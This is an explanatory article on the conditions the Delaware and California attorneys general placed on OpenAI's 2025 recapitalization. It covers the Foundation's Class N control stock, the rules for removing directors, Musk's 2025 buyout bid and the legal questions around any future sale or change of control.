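# Attorney general conditions on future sales or changes of control at OpenAI

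## The charity, the company and the two attorneys general

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is a business controlled by a charity. The charity is the OpenAI Foundation (the Foundation), a Delaware nonprofit corporation called OpenAI, Inc. until 28 October 2025. The business is OpenAI Group PBC (OpenAI Group), a for-profit company that builds and sells AI models. Their founding documents give both the same mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can outdo people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed the recapitalization, which turned its for-profit arm into OpenAI Group and gave investors ordinary shares. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, the chief legal officers of their states, could have challenged it in court, but both agreed not to, on conditions. Several of those conditions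 apply to any later sale of the company or change in who controls it.

California's conditions are in its Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) (the California memorandum), an agreement of 27 October between Attorney General Rob Bonta and the nonprofit. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection (the Delaware statement) the next day. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarizes the commitments she obtained.

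### From research charity to company

OpenAI's founders incorporated the nonprofit in Delaware on 8 December 2015. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's charity registry, lists Elon Musk and Sam Altman, now the chief executive, among the nonprofit's directors. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to pay for research and products on a larger scale. Investors were entitled to the subsidiary's profits up to a cap, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion from 2019 onward and reportedly had a claim to about 49 percent of the profits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. The nonprofit's board still governed the subsidiary. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, then reinstated him within days after most of the staff threatened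 to leave. In 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control, but in May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, it announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

### Owning shares and choosing directors

OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the holdings in OpenAI Group at the close of the recapitalization. OpenAI used a valuation of about $500 billion for the whole company.

| Holder | Share of OpenAI Group | Approximate value | Directors it appoints |
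|---|---|---|---|
| The Foundation | 26% | $130 billion | All |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion | None |
| Current and former employees, other investors | 47% | $235 billion | None |

The Foundation, with 26 percent, was not the largest single shareholder in OpenAI Group. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and usually have one vote per share, so a holder with 26 percent would need allies to choose the board. At OpenAI Group, all shares rise and fall in value proportionally, but only the Foundation can appoint directors, whatever the size of its stake. It holds this power through a special class of shares called Class N stock, and it can replace directors at any time.

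Under the California memorandum, the Foundation keeps its power over the board for as long as it holds Class N stock, whatever its percentage of the other stock. If OpenAI Group issued new shares equal to a tenth of those already in existence and the Foundation bought none, its stake would fall from 26 percent to about 23.6 percent, but its power over the board would not change. The Foundation could also keep its entire financial stake and still lose control if it gave up the Class N stock.

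Microsoft's leverage over OpenAI comes from contracts. Fortune reported that under the deal the two companies struck alongside the recapitalization, Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, and OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A partner on that scale can influence a company heavily without choosing any of its directors. The states' conditions mostly concern the legal power to choose the board and do little to restrict this kind of commercial influence.

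The Foundation is nonetheless very wealthy. Besides its shares, it holds a warrant, which is a contractual right to receive more shares later. The Foundation will receive them if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years, and the number it receives increases with the price above that mark. If the number of shares stayed the same, a tenfold rise would make the company worth around $5 trillion. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing for 2025. At the end of that year, the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, which made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. It started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and awarded about $41 million in grants that year.

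Nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is stock in the company it has to govern. Bret Taylor, who chairs the Foundation's board, presented that as a strength because the Foundation can spend more when the company does better. Owning the stock also gives the Foundation's directors a reason to be lenient with the company, because holding back a profitable model on safety grounds could cost the Foundation billions of dollars on paper.

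According to OpenAI's account of the new structure, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Taylor and Altman, also served on the board of OpenAI Group. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which can require safety measures, including halting a model's release. Kolter attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer, and a second Foundation director was to move to the same position within a year. OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid "fragmented governance", but it also means that when the Foundation supervises OpenAI Group, most of its directors supervise themselves. The law separates the two roles by giving directors different duties in each.

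### Property with a purpose and no owner

A charity can own, invest, license or sell property much as a company can, but it cannot pass the benefit to private people. OpenAI's founders wrote this rule into the certificate of incorporation they filed in 2015, and OpenAI attached a copy to its California registration. They made the nonprofit's property "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes and barred any of its income or assets from benefiting a director, an officer or any other private person. If the nonprofit dissolved, whatever remained after its debts would have to go to another charity or to a government for a public purpose. They also gave it no capital stock, so nobody can buy a share of the Foundation.

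Money from the sale of a charitable asset must serve the same purpose as the asset did. If the Foundation sold its 26 percent stake in OpenAI for $130 billion, it would have to use all of the cash for its charitable purpose. If its directors sold the stake to a friendly buyer for $65 billion, half of the value would be permanently lost to charity.

If a company lost its shareholders' money in a bad sale, they would notice and sue. The Foundation has no shareholders, and its donors no longer own the money they gave. Under its original bylaws, the only members were the directors then in office. They had the exclusive right to elect and remove directors, and they voted on any sale of substantially all the assets, so no outsider could vote directors out over a bad sale.

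Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit. The Delaware Department of Justice identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity", a group too large to hire a lawyer or vote out a director itself.

A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act with loyalty and care on someone else's behalf. Directors of an ordinary company owe this duty to the company and its shareholders. In the California memorandum, the Foundation agreed that its directors owe it to the Foundation, the mission and the public the Foundation exists to benefit, and that they must act in support of the mission. A director who voted to sell because the price would please OpenAI Group's investors would be serving those investors instead.

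The wording of the nonprofit's purpose matters because every later decision about the assets is judged against it. The 2015 certificate gave the specific purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology, which the nonprofit would seek to open-source "when applicable". It did not mention artificial general intelligence. By October 2025 the certificate contained the present mission, so the nonprofit must have amended it in between. A looser purpose would allow looser decisions about the assets, so the states' conditions cover the mission as well as the board.

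Charity law constrains the reasons for a sale and the price, but it does not forbid selling. A board that concluded, honestly and after careful study, that the mission would do better under another owner could argue that its duty favored a sale. The California memorandum leaves room for this argument because the Foundation's board still decides whether to give up the Class N stock. An attorney general who disagreed would have to show that the directors had failed in loyalty or care, or had strayed from the mission, which is harder than showing that they had broken a rule against selling.

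Jennings's office hired its own financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyze the transaction. She wanted the nonprofit to be treated fairly in money and in access to technology, the safety mission to come ahead of OpenAI Group's financial interests, and the nonprofit to stay in control. A fair price addresses only the first of these aims. A buyer who pays full value for control of OpenAI Group leaves the Foundation as rich as before but with no say over how the company develops or releases its models.

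### Why two states have a role

Delaware is involved because the founders incorporated the nonprofit there. Its law governs how the corporation runs internally, including the duties its directors owe.

California is involved because the charity operates and holds assets there. The state's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act (Government Code section 12580 and following) gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting charitable assets. The Act covers "foreign" nonprofit corporations, a term that includes those from other US states, if they do business or hold assets in California. The California memorandum relies on this coverage, and in it the Foundation accepted that it operates and holds charitable assets in the state.

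The Foundation could hardly have denied its connection to California. OpenAI had registered with the state's attorney general in August 2017 from an address in Mountain View, and gave 7 January 2016 as the date it first received assets. California requires registration within thirty days of first receiving assets, so by its own dates the nonprofit registered more than eighteen months late.

The two offices oversee largely the same duties. Although Bonta acts under California's supervision statute, the memorandum applies Delaware law to the conduct of the Foundation's directors. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024 and coordinated it with Bonta's. But their powers are separate and neither can waive the other's objections, so a future buyer who satisfied Delaware would still have to deal with California.

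The two attorneys general agreed not to object to the recapitalization, but they did not approve it the way a licensing agency approves a power plant. Bonta told Fortune that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan. He made that promise relying on what OpenAI had told his office, and on the condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts.

### What the company's directors must balance

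OpenAI Group does have owners, and its directors follow a different rule. It is a public benefit corporation (PBC), which the Delaware Code's *§ 362. Public benefit corporation defined; contents of certificate of incorporation* (2024) defines as a for-profit corporation intended to produce a public benefit and to operate responsibly and sustainably. Section 365 requires its directors to balance the financial interests of stockholders, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. OpenAI Group's certificate, the founding document that also sets the rights of each class of shares, names the mission as that benefit.

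OpenAI Group's directors have a looser duty than the Foundation's directors, who must act for the mission. They may balance the mission against investors' returns, except on safety and security, where they may consider only the mission. Most of the directors serve on both boards, and the California memorandum requires them to attend annual training on their duties in each role. Section 365, which sets the balancing rule, does not give people a claim against a director merely because they have an interest in the public benefit.

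The rule does change the directors' duties when someone offers to buy the company. Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware corporation must generally seek the highest price reasonably available, a principle known as Revlon after a 1986 case. The Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's main business court, has held that PBC directors need not pursue the highest price to the exclusion of the public benefit and the people affected, as Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) explains. So OpenAI Group's directors may reject the highest bidder for the sake of the mission, or accept that bidder if they have done the balancing.

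Being a public benefit corporation would not by itself keep OpenAI Group under the Foundation's control. OpenAI's May 2025 announcement called this form standard among companies pursuing artificial general intelligence, and nothing in it requires a charity to control the company. The Foundation's position depends instead on rights and promises drafted for OpenAI Group, which raises three questions. What keeps the Foundation in control, and how could it lose or give away that control? What steps are required before a later sale, merger or share issue? And who could sue if the Foundation or OpenAI Group skipped one of those steps?

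## 2024 to September 2025: a plan to give up control and a bid to buy it

Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit controlled the business through a contract. It owned all of OpenAI GP LLC, which had the power to manage the business under the for-profit arm's operating agreement. Investors could not outvote the nonprofit because this power did not depend on votes. The agreement bound every investor and employee, and it put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Not for Private Gain (2025), a campaign of open letters to the two attorneys general, described this arrangement as full management control.

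OpenAI began planning to turn its for-profit arm into a corporation, whose stockholders would elect its directors. The change required a decision about who would hold the votes, and it meant the nonprofit could keep control, give it away or sell it.

### Investors' deadlines and the states' leverage

Investors wanted ordinary shares in place of their rights to capped profits. OpenAI (2025) said in an April court filing that investors in its latest funding rounds had insisted on terms that would release them from certain funding commitments, or let them take their money back with interest, if it failed to simplify its capital structure. OpenAI had two years to make the change under the terms of its $6.6 billion round of October 2024, according to Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI*.

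The deadline gave the attorneys general leverage because either could sue to stop the plan. A lawsuit that ran past the deadline could have cost OpenAI billions of dollars of investment even if OpenAI eventually won, so the company had good reason to satisfy both offices first.

Jennings opened Delaware's review on 9 October 2024, after news reports of the plan. The Delaware Department of Justice retained Moelis as financial adviser and also hired independent counsel, so she had financial and legal advice that did not come from OpenAI. OpenAI intended to have advisers of its own choosing value the nonprofit's shares, and Moelis could check their work. Jennings's office did not include Moelis's figures when it announced the outcome, so outsiders cannot compare the two valuations.

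On 6 December 2024 Christopher Lamerdin, a California deputy attorney general, wrote to OpenAI asking how it would restructure, how it would transfer assets out of the nonprofit and what those assets were worth. His letter cited the clause in the nonprofit's founding documents that dedicates its assets to charity, and he wanted answers by 8 January. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta's office would not confirm whether OpenAI had replied. Meta, a competitor, also wrote to Bonta that month and urged him to stop the conversion. It argued that other startups would copy OpenAI and enjoy a nonprofit's tax status until they began to make money.

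### Shares without control

In *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, published on 27 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the old company for shares in the new one, at a value set by independent financial advisers. The nonprofit would then hire its own staff and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

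OpenAI said it proposed the plan because the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people who would finance the mission and left the nonprofit unable to do much besides control the company. Under the plan, the nonprofit would become one of the best-resourced in history.

The nonprofit would have been rich but would no longer have decided how OpenAI developed or released its models. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of AI policy, pointed out that OpenAI had not explained how it would distribute voting rights. He also worried, in The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024), that a well-funded nonprofit on the side would give the company too much room to become a "normal company".

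The plan also put no price on control, because the advisers were to value only the nonprofit's economic interest, meaning its claim on profits. Buyers usually pay extra, called a control premium, for a stake that comes with the power to run a company. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, estimated in the autumn of 2024 that OpenAI's control premium was at least $30 billion. He wanted OpenAI to pay it to a separate charity and cited Blue Cross of California as a precedent. That health insurer gave two foundations more than $3 billion in stock after moving assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s.

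In January 2025, Marc Toberoff, a lawyer for Elon Musk, wrote to both attorneys general that they had to secure at least fair market value for the charity's assets, and that he assumed they would arrange competitive bidding to set the price. Value the Markets' *Elon Musk-led group proposes buying OpenAI for $97.4 billion* quotes the letter. Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and owned a rival, xAI, was already suing to stop the restructuring. A month after the letter, Toberoff's clients made their own offer.

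### The offer of February 2025

On 10 February 2025 Toberoff sent the nonprofit's board a letter of intent on behalf of xAI and a group of investment firms that included Baron Capital, Valor and Atreides. They proposed to buy all the assets of OpenAI, Inc. for $97.375 billion in cash. The letter from Toberoff (2025) set these main terms:

- The price assumed that OpenAI's public statements about the nonprofit's ownership and "complete control" of the for-profit companies were accurate.
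- The buyers would first inspect the finances, contracts and records of the nonprofit and the for-profit companies, and could walk away if the results did not satisfy them.
- The deal would not depend on borrowing from outside lenders.
- The buyers expected to close within thirty days of finishing their inspection, and the offer would lapse on 10 May.

The letter did not oblige anyone to buy or sell. Both sides would first have had to negotiate and sign a full agreement, and the final price could have changed.

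In its April filing, OpenAI called the offer a sham. The letter came with no evidence that the group had the money, and none of the investors had examined the business. One of them, Ron Baron, said on television that he had committed $5 million, about 0.005 percent of the price. According to OpenAI, he also suggested that the purpose was to get "behind the wall" at the company. OpenAI was defending itself against Musk in the filing, so it had reason to present the bid unfavorably. Its directors had nevertheless met to discuss the letter, commissioned legal and financial analyses and asked senior employees for briefings.

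OpenAI's board unanimously rejected Musk's bid on 14 February. In the refusal letter, which Thurrott's *OpenAI Formally Rejects Buyout Offer* quotes, its lawyers wrote that the proposal was "not a bid at all" because Musk had added new conditions in court two days earlier, and that even the original proposal was not in the best interests of the mission. Taylor added that OpenAI was "not for sale".

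Each side accused the other of inconsistency. Musk was arguing in court that OpenAI could not transfer charitable assets for private gain. OpenAI replied that this constraint evidently did not apply "so long as Musk and his allies are the buyers", according to NDTV's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman's Fight Over $97.4 Billion OpenAI Bid Heats Up*. Musk offered to withdraw the bid if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. Taylor's statement was also hard to reconcile with that plan. Even if the nonprofit was not for sale, its board was considering giving up control of the company in a deal that put no separate price on that control.

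### Whether a charity can turn down more money

Musk's group could buy the nonprofit's assets but not the nonprofit itself, as Jill Horwitz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), explained to Fortune (2025). The legal question was therefore whether the board had to accept a high offer for those assets.

In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the people who control a charitable foundation have a special duty to "advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". Musk's bid put the two parts of this duty in conflict. Protecting the assets seems to favor accepting the highest offer, but advancing the goals can mean refusing even a high offer for an asset the charity needs for its work.

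Most experts reporters consulted thought the board could refuse Musk's bid. Robert Bartlett of Stanford told Bloomberg (2025) that the board was in a strong position. David Yosifon, a corporate governance law professor at Santa Clara University, pointed out in *How Musk's $97.4B bid could gum up OpenAI's for-profit conversion* that the law gives directors great authority to resist unsolicited bids. The same article quotes the opposing concern that Musk was exploiting the board's obligation "to not undersell the asset".

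In *Emergency pod*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded that week, Rose Chan Loui, who directs UCLA's center on philanthropy and nonprofits, discussed several practical reasons for refusing Musk's bid. He might not have had the money, or antitrust law might have blocked a purchase by a rival AI company, but it was not clear that either was true.

The December plan made it harder for the board to defend refusing the bid. A board that intends to keep control can refuse any bidder by citing the mission, but directors who have already decided that the mission doesn't require control have to explain why the charity should accept less for control than a buyer would pay. They could still argue that selling for less to someone they trusted was better for the mission. Andrew Nussbaum, a lawyer for OpenAI, hinted at this when he said it was not up to a competitor to decide what was best for the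 mission.

OpenAI was reportedly preparing to raise money at a valuation of $260 billion, with the nonprofit due to receive 25 percent of the new company. At that valuation, the nonprofit's stake would have been worth $65 billion, about $32 billion less than Musk's group offered. The difference is close to Weissman's estimate, but it is a crude measure of the value of control because the nonprofit also owned the right to all profits above the investors' caps, and nobody could say with confidence what those would be worth.

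Michael Dorff, another UCLA specialist, doubted that anyone could price control. If artificial general intelligence arrived within five years, he told Obsolete, it "could be worth almost infinite amounts of money". An auction would not have solved this problem, because bidders offer what control is worth to them, and the public may place a very different value on having a charity decide when to hold back a dangerous model.

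Within days of the refusal, the Financial Times reported that Altman and the board were considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, to preserve its directors' power as the company changed form, but had made no firm decision (Reuters, *OpenAI weighs special voting rights to guard against hostile takeovers, FT reports*, 2025). Companies often use such rights to keep founders in charge. At OpenAI, they would have protected the incumbent directors as well as the mission. OpenAI used the same basic method in October 2025, when it created the Class N stock.

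### The April letters

While the December plan was still in place, a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta on 9 April 2025, and the first Not for Private Gain letter went to the attorneys general on 17 April.

The coalition argued that the plan would divert charitable property and hand every important decision to a corporate board with no accountability for the public interest. It compared the case with nonprofit health providers that became for-profit companies in the 1990s and faced action from regulators. It asked Bonta to block the restructuring, obtain a proper valuation, and move the assets to charities "fully independent of OpenAI". It pointed to Musk's bid as a guide to the value. Its best argument was for independence, because even if the nonprofit received a fair price, the public would gain little if people loyal to the company decided how to spend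 it.

*Not for Private Gain* (2025) argued that the nonprofit should not sell its control at any price. Its signatories included former OpenAI employees, law professors and the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. They argued that the nonprofit's purpose was to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, and that cash could not buy back a comparable influence over the technology. They compared a sale to a hypothetical nonprofit for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. Chan Loui and Horwitz similarly wrote in *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* that the law lets a charity abandon its purpose only in extraordinary circumstances, which they did not find here.

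OpenAI argued that its mission depended on staying competitive. It said it needed enormous sums for computing power and staff, and that if it fell behind, companies without a charitable mission would build the technology instead. The signatories answered that the plan would remove the main thing distinguishing OpenAI from those companies, its nonprofit's duty to humanity. Investors disliked the unfamiliar profit caps, but the signatories noted that OpenAI had not explained why removing the caps required the nonprofit to give up control.

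They also warned the attorneys general that they could lose some of their own authority. Both could enforce the duties of a charity's directors. If a separate for-profit board ran the business, its stockholders could sue over the balance between profit and public benefit, but the attorneys general would no longer have authority over those decisions.

### Keeping control and dropping the caps

OpenAI changed course on 5 May 2025, announcing in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (OpenAI, 2025) that the for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation, but that the nonprofit would control it and own a large stake. Everyone would hold ordinary stock, and the profit caps would end. Altman wrote to employees that this was "not a sale, but a change of structure to something simpler".

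Taylor credited the decision to civic leaders and "constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice later described its part as "engagement and prompting". Public evidence does not show how hard the states pushed, or whether Musk's bid affected the board's thinking, but keeping control meant that the directors no longer had to say what it was worth.

The new plan also supported the signatories' point about the caps. Altman said the compromise worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. Investors apparently cared more about getting conventional shares than about ending the nonprofit's control.

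Not for Private Gain's organizers called the announcement a possible step in the right direction, but they argued in their May 2025 letter that "control" could mean much less than before. The table shows their assessment of six safeguards, based on what OpenAI had disclosed by then.

| Safeguard | Before restructuring | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Yes | No | Not by default |
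| Leaders owe the purpose a duty that the attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No | Not by default |
| Profits above a cap go to the nonprofit | Yes | Reportedly no | No |
| Most directors are independent | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Artificial general intelligence belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | Not by default | Not by default |
| OpenAI will stop competing with, and assist, a safety-minded rival that is close to success | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

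They considered the first two the most important. The directors of a public benefit corporation have a legal balancing duty even if a charity appoints them. If the nonprofit dismissed a board for putting profit first, the new directors would have the same duty and might feel bound to make the same choice. A controlling stockholder also has less power than a manager. It can elect directors and perhaps remove them, but it does not run the company day to day. In May 2025, it was reportedly still undecided whether the nonprofit would be able to remove directors. The attorneys general supervise the nonprofit's board, so any weakness in that board's power would also weaken their oversight.

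The organizers proposed writing a primary duty to the mission into the new company's certificate. They also wanted the nonprofit to have explicit power to dismiss directors and executives, and protection against anyone amending or diluting its rights.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI answered the coalition's petition on 15 May, ten days after dropping the plan the coalition had attacked. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) gave some details that the 5 May announcement had left out. The nonprofit would have sole power to appoint the company's directors and could remove them "at any time, for any reason". The company would also need the nonprofit's consent for major decisions, including changing its mission, selling the company or making any other deal that transferred control of it.

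The lawyers rejected the claim that OpenAI had diverted charitable assets. They wrote that when the nonprofit transferred assets to its for-profit arm in 2019, it received an interest of equal value in return, based on an independent valuation. Its main assets since then had been its stakes in the business, which it still held. They cited the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that controls the for-profit developer of the Firefox browser, as evidence that the arrangement was ordinary. They added that the health-care cases relied on a California statute specific to health facilities.

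Their most effective argument was that Bonta had no reason to put a value on control the nonprofit would keep, so Musk's bid would have been irrelevant "even had that bid been genuine". This was a good answer to a petition against the December plan, but it works only while the nonprofit stays in control. If the Foundation later agreed to give up that control, its directors would again have to explain what it was worth and how losing it served the mission.

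### The stake and the final negotiations

OpenAI still had to compensate the nonprofit for the removal of the profit caps. On 11 September 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would get a stake worth $100 billion. Weissman objected the next day in Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*. He argued that removing the caps had raised OpenAI's value, by then an estimated $500 billion, and that the nonprofit should receive at least the whole increase. If the company would have been worth $350 billion with the caps in place, for example, the nonprofit should have received at least $150 billion. The stake was worth about $130 billion at closing, but it is impossible to tell whether that met Weissman's test without a valuation of the company under the old caps.

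Weissman also disagreed with Not for Private Gain about the remedy. He thought the nonprofit had become a rubber stamp for the company, so giving it both control and a huge stake would shield the company from ordinary stockholders without making it accountable to the public. He asked the attorneys general to dissolve the nonprofit and give its assets to new charities, or at least to send the payment elsewhere.

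Meanwhile, Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI on 5 September after a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide that each followed extensive use of ChatGPT. They said the company and the wider industry were "not where they need to be" on safety. Jennings later called the recapitalization talks "a long and intensive negotiation". OpenAI and the two offices settled the final terms in October 2025.

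## October 2025: the rights that keep the Foundation in control

Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit managed the business itself. Under the October 2025 terms, it chooses the directors who manage the business, and a committee of its board can block a release on safety grounds. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) said that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) said that the nonprofit had control over safety decisions and the choice of directors, but "otherwise no". Both described the same rights, but they disagreed about how much control the nonprofit gets from choosing directors once those directors start making decisions.

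OpenAI wrote some of these rights into OpenAI Group's certificate, which Obsolete obtained and published on the day of the recapitalization. The California memorandum reproduces several of the certificate's clauses but not the one on removing directors, which Not For Private Gain's organizers summarized in their statement. The Delaware statement numbers its matching conditions differently, and Not For Private Gain (2026) paired them with California's in a September update. The last column of the table follows California's wording.

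| Right or safeguard | California paragraph | Delaware paragraph | Lasts only while the Foundation holds Class N stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Foundation directors' duty to the mission | 5 | 4 | No |
| Approval right over listed acts, such as a sale | 7 | 5 | Yes |
| Mission-only rule for safety decisions | 8 | 6 | Not stated |
| Committee's approval right over safety-related acts | 9 | 7 | Not stated |
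| Committee's power to halt releases | 11 | 9 | Not stated |
| A second director who serves only the Foundation | 14 | 12 | Not stated |
| Majority of independent directors at OpenAI Group | 15 | 13 | Not stated |

### Appointing and removing directors

The Foundation's ordinary shares give it a claim on OpenAI Group's value, and its Class N stock gives it power over the board. Donovan reported in *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* that the certificate of incorporation authorizes OpenAI Group to issue up to 17,870,000,001 common shares and about 5.5 billion preferred shares. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, described the Class N stock as a single special share, which would explain the final 1 in the common stock total. If they are right, the Foundation's power over the board depends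 on one share out of a possible 23.4 billion.

The Foundation's board can appoint a director by its own vote, without having to call a stockholders' meeting or win anyone else's support. When a director leaves, the board chooses the successor.

The Foundation has the exclusive right to appoint directors, but its right to remove them is not exclusive. Paragraph 2 of the memorandum uses the word "sole" only for the power to appoint, and the Delaware Department of Justice made the same distinction in its announcement. But Obsolete reported that the nonprofit would have "sole authority to appoint and remove directors".

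Stockholders can also remove directors. Not For Private Gain read Article V of the certificate as requiring a two-thirds vote of the stockholders for removal, and as barring holders other than the Foundation from removing more than a third of the board in any twelve months. OpenAI Group had eight directors at closing and seven after Larry Summers left, so those holders could have removed two a year. They could have removed four of the seven, a majority, in just over a year by removing two at the start and two more after twelve months.

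Stockholders can remove a director, but only the Foundation can fill the vacancy, and nothing in the memorandum prevents it from choosing a replacement with the same views. Not For Private Gain's organizers still thought the removal power weakened the Foundation's control, because stockholders could use it against directors who seemed too devoted to the mission. A director who wants to keep the seat might give in to investors before anyone calls a vote.

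The Foundation's ordinary stake determines how hard a two-thirds vote is to win. Suppose every share carries one vote and removal takes two thirds of all votes, including those not cast. If the Foundation votes its 26 percent against a removal, the holders of the other 74 percent would have to cast about 90 percent of their votes in favor to reach 66.7 percent. In general, if the Foundation holds a fraction *f* of the votes, the others need (2/3) ÷ (1 − *f*) of theirs.

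| Foundation's share of the votes | Share of all other votes needed to remove a director |
|---|---|
| 26% | 90% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 0% | 67% |

Given the stakes held at closing, nobody could have removed a director over the Foundation's objection without Microsoft's votes. Employees and other investors held 47 percent, short of the required two thirds. Even with Microsoft's 27 percent, a removal would have needed about 84 percent of the votes held by employees and other investors. The Foundation could have blocked any removal with the support of holders of another 7 percent or slightly more of the stock.

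These figures depend on which shares vote. Not For Private Gain's organizers counted the Foundation's 26 percent as votes it could use against a removal, which implies that ordinary shares vote on removal. But a clause in the California memorandum suggests that voting rights may differ by class. Under it, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's approval to create stock that votes on electing directors, except when it issues Class B common stock in an acquisition or authorizes more Class B stock. That exception would be unnecessary if Class B stock had no vote connected with the board. If some classes cannot vote on removal, the Foundation's share of the votes could be higher or lower than its share of the company.

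### Keeping the board without the stake

The Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still appoint every director. Aguilar and Bracy, members of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups, presented this as a risk that investors might overlook. People who bought stock in OpenAI could find that its controller had no money in the company and was legally required to put the mission ahead of the share price.

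The Foundation has a reason to sell some shares. It has promised $25 billion for work on health and on protecting society from AI's risks, and nearly all of its wealth is stock in OpenAI Group. Raising the full amount by selling stock at the closing valuation would reduce its stake from 26 to 21 percent. The other holders would then need about 84 percent of their votes to remove a director, down from 90, but the Foundation's power to appoint directors would not change.

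Selling shares could even make the Foundation a better supervisor. It would lose less on paper by holding back a profitable model, so its directors would have less reason to be lenient. The warrant, however, would still reward a tenfold rise in the share price within fifteen years. Not For Private Gain's organizers objected that this gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when the public might need caution. If the Foundation sold its shares and kept the warrant, it would gain from very rapid growth and lose little from a fall in the price.

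### The choice to give up control

The Foundation's control has no expiry date, but it lasts only "so long as" the Foundation holds the Class N stock. Paragraph 2 of the California memorandum lets the Foundation's own board decide when to relinquish that stock, "if ever". It does not require the consent of either attorney general, a minimum price, or more than an ordinary vote of the directors. The notice duty would give California at least 21 days' warning of a change of control, but no power to block it.

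If the Foundation gave up the Class N stock, it would lose its power to appoint and remove directors and its right to approve sales and other listed acts. The mission-only rule for safety decisions would also become easier to repeal, because the Foundation can refuse changes to Article III of the certificate, which contains the rule, only while it holds that stock. The memorandum would remain in force, because both sides must consent in writing to end it, but paragraph 2 would no longer guarantee the Foundation any power over the board.

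The safety committee's powers might survive a change of control, because they come partly from a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group that the memorandum does not tie to the Class N stock. The contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a new owner could end it.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the choice to the Foundation. In its Charter, the statement of principles for carrying out its mission, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence first, and to start assisting it. Keeping that promise might mean merging with the other project or handing it control, which a permanent ban on giving up the stock could prevent. The directors' duty to the mission also forbids them to give up the stock simply because investors want them to.

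Fried (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, criticized OpenAI and its rival Anthropic for raising money from investors and then letting "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit to sacrifice. According to Fried, the only earlier case was Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker formerly owned by Unilever, where the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. Anthropic adopted what Fried calls a "kill switch", which lets a large enough majority of investors dismiss its guardians.

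The argument shows why investors might pay to be rid of the Class N stock, though a single failure at an ice cream company is weak evidence about how to govern AI. Harm to investors also does not by itself prove that the guardians failed, since they are supposed to give up profit when the mission requires it. The October terms give OpenAI's investors no kill switch, because a two-thirds vote can remove some of OpenAI Group's directors but cannot end the Foundation's power to name new ones. Investors who wanted to end that power would have to persuade the Foundation's board to give it up.

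### Safety decisions and the mission

On safety and security, the certificate requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission, instead of balancing interests as they usually must. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law allows this exception because it puts the board in charge of a company's business unless the certificate provides otherwise.

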